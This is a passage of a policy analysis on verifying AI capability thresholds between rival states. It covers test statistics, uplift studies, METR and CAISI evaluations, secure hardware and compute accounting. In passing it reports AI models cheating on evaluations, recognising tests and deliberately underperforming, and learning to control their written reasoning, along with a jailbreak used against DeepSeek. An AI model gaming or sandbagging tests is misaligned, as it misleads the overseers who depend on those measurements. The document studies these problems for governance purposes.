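The low threshold catches 1.8 more dangerous models than the high threshold but requires 150 more tests, or about 83 for each additional model caught. The high threshold requires about seven tests for each dangerous model it catches. Running 83 tests is a small effort if one missed model could contribute to a pandemic, but it looks like a lot if the harm is moderate and recoverable. More than half of the models flagged under the low threshold would be harmless, so banning every flagged model would be harder to defend than requiring a closer look.

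The comparison also assumes that testers do equally good work on four times as many models, which a unit with a fixed staff of 36 may not manage. If the detection rate under the low threshold falls below 72%, testers catch fewer than 7.2 dangerous models, the number they would catch under the high threshold at a 90% detection rate.

A power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, would catch more dangerous models with less testing than a lower threshold would require. If researchers or whistleblowers draw attention to one of the two dangerous models below the high threshold, testers examine 51 models and catch 8.1 on average, which is half the gain from the low threshold. But they can examine that model only after someone has noticed what it can do. The regulator can still restrict access if the model runs on its developer's servers, but it cannot recall the copies if the developer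 has already published the weights.

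## What a capability test can and cannot establish

A capability test can show that a model can do a task, but it cannot show that the model is unable to do it, because a model that fails with the prompts, tools and time the testers gave it might succeed for someone else. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, therefore treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on capability. A third party with more computing power, better software around the model or a clearer understanding of its strengths can exceed the developer's result.

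A lower bound on a system's capability is enough to bring it under a rule, but exempting it requires an upper bound. For example, the worked clause covers a system only if at least 20% of novices succeed with it. If 25% of the testers' novices succeed, the system meets that condition, and better testing could only strengthen the finding. If 8% succeed, the clause exempts the system, but the exemption is sound only if no other prompts, tools or training would have raised the figure to 20%.

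Even a success needs checking, because the model may have cheated. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Testers may credit a model with a skill it lacks if they count a cheated task as a success, or overlook a skill it has if they count the task as a failure, because a model that found a shortcut never had to do the task properly.

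### Why a capable model can fail

Weak elicitation is the best-documented reason. Even a little further training can change a result considerably. In METR's fine-tuning experiments of April 2026, researchers trained four reasoning models on small sets of examples in which a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. After training, the models' average rate of controlling their written reasoning on different tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. A 5% threshold would have exempted a model with the average score before this training and covered it afterwards. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites earlier METR work in which changing the elicitation affected results on some agent tasks much more than changing the model version. In a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, a better setup nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software repairs.

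Outside testers often have little time to find the best setup. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks in September, with ten business days of access through Anthropic's interface. Someone who had stolen the weights could spend months on a single task and retrain the model for it. METR cautioned that its evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

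A model may also be tested without a tool that it would have in use. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testers usually examine one model at a time, while an attacker could combine two. Two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical detail, may each fail alone at a task they would complete together. Better prompts and tools also tend to appear soon after a model's release, so the Forum suggests adding a buffer for future techniques or giving each result an expiry date.

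A model that fails a harmless stand-in for one of the most dangerous tasks might still help with the real task in a way that nobody thought to test. A test with clear instructions and a working laboratory can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is, because it removes obstacles that an attacker would face.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, or perform below its ability. This does little to weaken a positive result, but it can make a negative one almost uninformative. Further failed attempts normally make a negative result more convincing, but a model that is underperforming may keep failing however many prompts testers try. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a capable model can behave exactly as a model without the ability would, so behavioural tests give no upper bound on ability unless the model cooperates. Testing the same model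 more intensively does not change that, although a more discerning evaluator may. The proof does not establish how often real models underperform. But anyone who concludes from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that it performed as well as it could.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see none can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The highest success rate they cannot reject is

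*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is more than about 30. After 100 failures, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance that an ability that works 1% of the time would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
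| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Even if an ability works only 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who stopped at 100 attempts would have a 37% chance of never seeing it work.

The number of test attempts should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker could make. If negotiators want an attacker who makes *m* attempts to have at most a 10% chance of any success, testers need *n* = *m* × ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 attempts without a success, or about 28 test attempts for each attempt by the attacker. For an attacker who makes 500 attempts, testers need about 14,200. They can run that many if the task is a software exercise that a computer marks, but not if each attempt takes a novice three months in a laboratory.

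The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once, but someone with 500 candidate recipes, five of which work, may need a laboratory experiment to check each one, which would make a 1% success rate much less useful. Tests for a hacking threshold should therefore allow many more attempts than tests for tasks whose results are slow and costly to check.

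Testing a model only on full attempts at a long task can understate what an attacker could do with it. If a model gets each step of a five-step task right 20% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 3,100 attempts, so 100 full attempts would almost certainly all fail. But an attacker who can check each step and try it up to 20 times before moving on has a 94% chance of completing the task. Testers can avoid this mistake by allowing retries or by testing the steps separately, provided that they have identified the right steps.

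Repeating a test cannot correct an error that affects every attempt. If testers use a poor prompt or leave out a necessary tool, 14,200 failures are hardly more informative than 100. The confidence figure applies only to the setup they tested, so part of a testing budget is better spent trying different setups than repeating one.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR ran into several of these difficulties when it updated its time-horizon measurements, which rate a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results for public models on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people much longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks that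 no program can mark.

Progress remained exponential on tasks with a checkable answer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did less well on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on judgement tasks too. Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

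Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that the tests have become too easy for the models. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks in its collection. A test that a model nearly always passes gives no upper bound on its ability, so METR needed longer tasks. But most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates. There are also few judgement tasks, so progress on them is hard to predict, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are inherently much harder to study and quantify.

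The cost of new tests adds to the problem. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that the graduate-level science test GPQA had cost about $100,000, and harder tests cost more. When no test is hard enough, assessors fall back on opinion. In the essay's example, Anthropic asked researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. Their answer may well have been correct, but a rival government would have little reason to rely on it.

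Uncertainty about the human times carries over to the models' scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is fairly secure, but the horizons themselves are less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value of a horizon measured at 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current rate of progress, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so a treaty with a 40-hour threshold might start to apply about four months early or late.

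Measurement uncertainty can hide smaller differences between models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's measurements, notes that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. A trend over several years is still visible despite wide intervals, but a threshold requires a decision about each model individually.

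Success on tidy test tasks can also overstate how well a model does ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 and nine minutes. Naam is an investor and he reconstructed the benchmark side of the comparison, so the exact ratios may be unreliable. The finding that models do worse in ordinary work is more credible, because OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. A threshold based on the tidy tasks would therefore tend to cover models before they reach the same level in ordinary work. The gap may be smaller for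 attackers, who can choose jobs that suit the model and discard its failures, while employees need help with whatever their job requires.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much better people do with a model than without it, which is closer to what the worked clause requires. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of a related design. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

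Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the newer model helps people more with that task, but it is very limited evidence about attackers. Both groups had an AI model, so the comparison does not show what people could do without one. The task was legitimate computing work with a score that participants could measure as they worked, whereas someone making a weapon may not know for weeks whether a step has worked. METR also measured speed. A model that halves the time needed for something people can already do is less worrying than one that lets them do something they could not do before, although the time saved would matter to a group that feared discovery.

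A study for the worked clause would keep the random assignment but use that clause's novices, baseline and tasks. It would also have to be large. Suppose eight of 40 people succeed with the model and two of 40 succeed without it. Those rates, 20% and 5%, exactly meet the clause's two conditions, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the estimate would take about 320 people in each group, for up to three months.

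Few regulators could run an uplift study for every new model. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically, then applying the findings to representative models. A treaty body might run one large study a year and use tests that need fewer resources to judge whether later models are more capable than the one studied. The body's findings about later models would depend on how well those tests predict uplift.

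### Rules for uncertain results

Since no test can prove that a model lacks an ability, an agreement needs a rule for models that fail the test. The simplest is to set the trigger well below the danger level, by a margin as large as the likely gap between the test result and the model's real ability. In METR's fine-tuning experiments, a little training tripled the measured success rate. If better elicitation could also triple novices' success rate, a danger level of 20% would require a trigger below 7%. To distinguish that rate from a baseline of 5%, testers would need more than 1,000 people in each group. A margin also offers little protection against a model that underperforms, because nobody knows by how much it is underperforming.

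An agreement can instead fix how hard the testers must try. It could specify the number of attempts, the weeks of expert work, the tools and the computing power for further training. Developers would know when testing ends, and two teams would be more likely to reach the same answer. However, a negative result would mean only that the system did not show the ability under these conditions. This is useful only if the conditions resemble an attacker's, and the Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 75% for linking its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but noted that the developer could have specified those resources and the computing power used for fine-tuning.

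A testing budget modelled on a small criminal group would be too small to show what an intelligence service could do with stolen weights. The budget should also be larger for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends thorough elicitation before any release after which the developer cannot control the model. It also recommends that developers publish the testing conditions with each result. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, a modest budget and a date for retesting may be enough.

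If an inconclusive result counts as crossing the threshold, developers gain nothing from running weak tests. OpenAI has voluntarily taken this approach. It added safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent after it could not rule out that they would help people create biological weapons, as Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* recounts, and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. If these were false alarms, the companies only added some unneeded safeguards, but a treaty that banned the models would have done far more harm.

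False alarms could also be common. Suppose a rule exempts a model only if testers can rule out a success rate of 1% or more, which takes 299 attempts without a success. A model with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would still have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once and losing its exemption. Testers can reduce such errors by making more attempts and allowing a few successes, but that does not help when the tests are too easy. If the leading models pass every test that testers can build, the results are inconclusive and the rule covers all of those models, whether or not each one is dangerous.

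More access does not always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a finding would trigger regulatory duties if a plausible crossing were enough, but not if the regulator had to prove one.

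Many of the most important cases therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals disagree about who should bear it. There are good practical reasons to place it on the developer, who has the weights, the training records and the staff who know the model best, and who would otherwise benefit from a regulator's small budget. But the developer may be unable to provide that proof. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list what it would take to prove sufficient elicitation even if the developer or the model were deliberately underperforming, and warn that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

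Developers of weaker models can also use what the Frontier Model Forum describes as a relative assessment, showing that a new model scores consistently below an older one that assessors have already judged safe. This puts a reasonable upper bound on the new model's dangerous capabilities without a test for each danger, as long as the model is not specialised and did not underperform on the tests. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to compare it with. If the agreement required that developer to prove safety before further training, it would halt frontier development until the science of testing improved. That would suit MIRI, which wants a halt, but not a government that had joined to keep building under supervision.

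## Whether one state can trust another state's results

A government that tests its own companies' models has to worry mainly about the quality of the tests. When the results come from a rival government, it also has to consider that the rival may be lying. Suppose state A reports that its most capable model is below the threshold in an agreement, and state B must decide whether to go on restraining its own developers. B can rely on the report only if it believes five things:

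1. A tested the model it actually holds, not a weaker version.
2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. The test had not leaked into the model's training.
4. A reported the scores truthfully.
5. A has no stronger model that it is hiding.

The tested model can differ from the one in use without any fraud. Scher and Thiergart, in a MIRI study of ways to verify AI agreements, note that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it. A rival state could also create such a difference deliberately. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, observes that states are uncertain what an adversary's models could do in other settings or after further training on specific data. If one state's army had trained its own copy of a model on weapons data, a rival would learn little about that copy from tests of the civilian version.

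If a test's answers leak by accident, a model that has seen them usually scores higher and so looks more dangerous than it is. A state relying on another's results should worry more about a deliberate leak, because developers who know the questions can train a model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Even honest testers miss abilities when their elicitation is weak.

### How the doubts combine

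If B is 90% sure of each of the five beliefs, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or 59%. To be 90% sure of the whole report, B would need to be about 98% sure of each. Becoming certain of just one belief, such as that A tested the right model, would raise B's confidence in the report only from 59% to 66%. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is hiding a stronger model, better testing cannot raise its confidence in the report above 50%.

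In practice the beliefs are linked, because a government willing to falsify scores would probably also be willing to hide a model. If B is 90% confident in each belief, the chance that all are true could be as low as 50%, if at most one can be false, or as high as 90%, if they are either all true or all false together. Multiplying the probabilities therefore exaggerates B's doubt when most of it comes from a single worry about A's good faith.

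The 59% is the chance that the report is sound, which is lower than the chance that the model is below the threshold. If the report is unsound, B is left with its earlier estimate. If that estimate was 50%, the chance that the model is below the threshold is 59% plus half of the remaining 41%, or about 80%. That chance is lower if A is more likely to falsify a report when it has something to hide. B might accept a one-in-five chance of a violation if the agreement only requires notification and safety tests, but would find it much harder to accept if it had halted its own frontier training in return.

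### Reasons to misreport

A state can gain by misreporting a model's ability in either direction. Understating it lets the state's developers escape restrictions, while overstating it may deter an adversary, attract investment or give the state something to trade away in negotiations. Under most threshold agreements the motive to understate is stronger, because crossing the threshold brings restrictions. A state's report that a model has crossed the threshold is therefore more believable than a report that it has not.

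Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A's model is above the threshold. B expects A to admit a real crossing 40% of the time, and to claim a false one 5% of the time to look strong. If A admits a crossing, B should raise its estimate to 77%. If A reports a clean result, B should lower it only to 21%. Yet an agreement depends on clean results, since each side needs them from the other to keep its own restrictions in place.

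Negotiators can make clean results more informative by making the consequences of admitting a crossing milder. If a crossing led to extra safeguards instead of a ban, and concealing one led to severe penalties, A might admit 80% of crossings. A clean report would then reduce B's estimate of the probability that A has crossed the threshold to 8%. This argument for mild first consequences is of little use to MIRI and others who want an agreement to forbid dangerous systems altogether.

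### Ways to check

B has four main ways to check A's report without simply taking A's word.

| Method | What it can establish | What A exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting inspectors | How A ran and scored the test, and how hard the testers tried | Code, methods and perhaps weights | Available now if A consents |
| Secured hardware | That the tested model and the model in use are the same | Very little, if the hardware is secure | One to four years away, as estimated in late 2024 |
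| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model gave a particular answer | The answers, but not the weights | Working prototype |
| Intelligence on deployment | Signs that A is using a stronger model | Nothing voluntarily | Available now, with gaps |

**Inspectors** could watch A's researchers run the tests or, if given access to the code, run tests alongside them. They are the most useful of the four for elicitation, because they can ask for a different prompt, another tool or further training when a result looks suspiciously weak. But they may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running, and they learn nothing about sites they do not visit.

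They also learn the most about A's secrets. A rival may value A's training methods far more than the test score. For checks on training runs, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Hickey draws on Vaynman and Volpe, who argue that inspections are more likely to reveal military weaknesses when a technology is used widely in both civilian and military systems. General-purpose AI models are such a technology. Building AI data centres away from military sites, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, would reduce this risk but would not protect information in the models themselves.

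The two states could instead test in a data centre that both trust not to leak. That would give testers deep access with less exposure, but B would still need to confirm that A had brought the right model.

Secured hardware offers a way to check that the model in use is the one that was tested. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code and keeps the data hidden, even from the machine's owner. When state A's model is tested, the chip calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the weights and code, and signs it with a secret key. Another chip does the same when the model is later in use, and state B compares the two hashes. B can do this without seeing the weights or revealing its questions to A.

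Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a routine update would look like a different model. Scher and Thiergart propose tamper-resistant records of every modification, which might show that one model is a slightly changed version of another. Tests that involve further training are also harder to run this way, because both sides would first have to approve exactly what the testers may do and see.

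In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered the method nearly solved in theory and estimated that it would take one to four years to develop. The secure mode on Nvidia's H100 then worked only on a single chip, but large models run on many. Nvidia had also not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a government would have ample time to carry out on chips in its own buildings. They warn that if existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair, it could take multiple years before states can be highly confident that testers have the right model and that no secrets leak. That estimate does not cover elicitation, which they regard as a long-term scientific problem.

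Cryptographic proof could reduce the need to trust chips. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the company and its academic partners present FlashProve, software that lets a provider prove that a particular model produced a given response. The provider first commits to the model with a file that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. Anthropic lists checking compliance with rules for pacing AI among the software's possible uses.

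*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a trial on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes. A single H100 then generated proofs for about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof of a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Generating proofs took roughly 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load.

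Proving every answer from a busy chatbot would take too much computation, but a government could afford to prove the results of a test. Ruling out a rare hacking ability might take 14,200 attempts. If each attempt were 1,024 tokens long, one H100 chip could prove them all in about 37 hours. If each were a million tokens of work by an agent, and the proving speed held for texts that long, 100 of these chips would need about 15 days.

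But the proof would not stop A from committing to a weaker model, or from running the test more often than agreed and submitting only the failures. B could prevent the second by supplying the questions and fixing the random numbers that influence the model's answers. But A sees the questions when it runs the model, so B could use each set only once. The software is also still a prototype. The team has formally proved the protocol's security, but does not promise that the code matches the protocol exactly.

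To confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested, B would need proofs from both. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop on AI verification, considers proof of which model version is running feasible with current methods and commercially useful, so developers may build it for their own purposes, such as detecting tampering by insiders. Proving how a model was trained is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it examines.

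**Intelligence gathering** is the only one of the four aimed directly at finding a hidden model. Scher and Thiergart expect states to deploy powerful AI widely because it is so valuable, which would let outsiders infer its ability from economic effects or by using it. Spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff could reveal projects that a state keeps internal. But AI research and hacking are among both the most worrying uses and the hardest to observe. If B learned of a hidden model from a spy, it might be unable to show other parties the evidence without losing the source.

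### American tests of Chinese models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreign governments can test them without permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has repeatedly done so. Few cases will offer better conditions for checking a rival's model, because the testing state can obtain the same model as everyone else, and other laboratories can repeat the tests if they doubt the scores.

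NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first of these evaluations, which appeared in September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. When CAISI used a common method of getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This second comparison concerns safeguards, so it does not show the full capabilities of any of the models.

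CAISI reached similar conclusions about later models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing firm Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model. In a simulated attack on a network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it, according to Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The British and American results for DeepSeek are broadly consistent, which makes a large error by either institute less likely. But the two governments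 are close allies, so China might not regard their results as independent.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two institutes' joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were public. They found it significantly below the leading models at hacking. On a test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reported. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

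Moonshot later released the weights, so a Chinese laboratory that has the test can now check the 32.2% figure. It cannot check the 76.2% figure in the same way, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions keep them on. Anyone outside the two governments and the American companies therefore has to trust the 76.2% figure.

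CAISI's use of private benchmarks creates a similar difficulty. Its first DeepSeek evaluation combined public tests with ones CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on it, but also prevents outsiders from repeating it. B can have a test that probably hasn't leaked or a score that anyone can reproduce, but it is hard to have both for long. One compromise is to publish each set of questions after use and write new ones, though writing them becomes expensive as the tests get harder.

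A state may also distrust results because of the tester's motives. When NIST released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI's mandate includes assessing the state of international AI competition. This doesn't show that its measurements are wrong, and anyone can repeat the public benchmarks. But a rival would have reason to suspect CAISI's choice of tests and comparisons, just as the US government would suspect a Chinese institute that declared American models dangerous.

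American politicians have not treated the tests as conclusive either. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in which Republican committee chairmen warned that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If evaluators may miss such behaviour even when they have the weights, a score sent from Beijing would offer much less assurance. The tests also cover only the models that Chinese developers chose to publish, so they cannot show whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or the Chinese government has a stronger one in reserve.

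### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most capable American models are closed, so outsiders depend on what the developer shows them. In 2026, METR obtained unusually deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study took over eleven weeks, from August to October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

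METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's own threshold for AI research includes a doubling in the speed of progress, and the evidence was compatible with progress either above or below that rate.

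Readers cannot examine most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

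METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a reader who is certain of METR's honesty must therefore rely on its judgement.

METR's access did clarify how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true factor above two plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but a foreign government reading only that statement could not have known how close the company was to a factor of two.

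Anthropic's incentives were mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for slower progress. Investors might welcome rapid acceleration, but crossing a threshold would bring new duties. An outsider could not easily have guessed whether the company would overstate its figures, understate them, or report them accurately.

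Other work by METR suggests that heavy redaction is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The report covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is probably more valuable to competitors, so companies have more reason to withhold it.

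METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

The redactions are a more serious obstacle to an agreement between rivals than they were for METR. Anthropic withheld information that might help other developers, and B's developers are the ones A would want to stay ahead of. B could trust a non-profit that is based in A's country and depends on A's companies for access, or it could ask to send its own experts, whom A would have the strongest reasons to refuse. Scher and Thiergart observe that outside evaluations today depend almost entirely on trusting developers not to act as adversaries. Joint tests might ease the problem, but they would not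 remove A's reason for secrecy.

### Whether compute is easier to verify

A state that reports training compute also has to be believed, but about fewer things.

| What B must believe | Capability result | Compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| The report concerns the right model | Required | Required: the total must include every stage of that model's training |
| The testers drew out its full ability | Required | Does not arise |
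| The test had not leaked | Required | Does not arise |
| A reported truthfully | Required | Required |
| A is hiding nothing stronger | Required | Required: no undeclared sites or runs |

If a state is 90% confident in each belief it must hold, and the beliefs are independent, it can be 73% confident in a compute count, which requires three, and 59% confident in a capability assessment, which requires five. A compute count avoids doubts about whether the model cooperated and whether the testers were skilled enough. These doubts are also among the hardest to resolve, because secured hardware and cryptographic proofs do not show that testers drew out a model's full ability.

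So far, however, this advantage is mostly theoretical. Ansari finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European, American and British systems have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Compute figures in company filings are no better verified today than test scores in safety reports.

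Auditors could improve on this by visiting a data centre and accounting for its use. The operator would declare what its chips had been doing, the auditors would check a sample by rerunning parts of the work, and the operator would then show that too little time was left over for a forbidden run. By the arithmetic MIRI's drafters used for 16 chips, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about twelve days. To rule out a run of that size, auditors would need to account for about 97% of the site's chip time over a year.

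Even an honest declaration of training compute may be imprecise. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP might have involved 1.5 × 10^25. Auditors also cannot yet rely on power use and network traffic to reveal what chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

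Counters inside the chips would be more reliable if the chips' owners could not alter them. The H100 already counts its operations, but those counters are meant for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant versions, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. That is no sooner than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for secure tests.

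Compute has a more lasting advantage in the search for hidden projects. Large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can count or look for, while a trained model can fit on a few disks. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the few factories that make them over searching for secret data centres. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only total training compute, or the share of chips used for training, would not be enough to expose covert development.

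An agreement with a capability threshold would need the same tracking of chips. Testing a declared model cannot show that A lacks a better one, so B would have to know where A's chips are and how they have been used. Tracking can limit the size of a secret training run, but that limit gives less assurance as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a hidden site with a tenth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model could train one a year later with the same chips.

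## Joint testing between states

A state that distrusts a rival's test results could help run the tests. Governments use "joint testing" to describe several arrangements, which differ in how much each side must reveal to the other and in how a treaty could use the results.

| Arrangement | What the states do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Exchange advice on how to test | No finding about any model |
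| Parallel testing | Run the same test on the same model, each in its own laboratory | Two scores, which may disagree |
| Testing together | Design the test, run it and interpret the results as one team | One finding that both states helped to reach |
| Mutual acceptance | Accept each other's results without repeating the tests | One finding, as reliable as the laboratory behind it |

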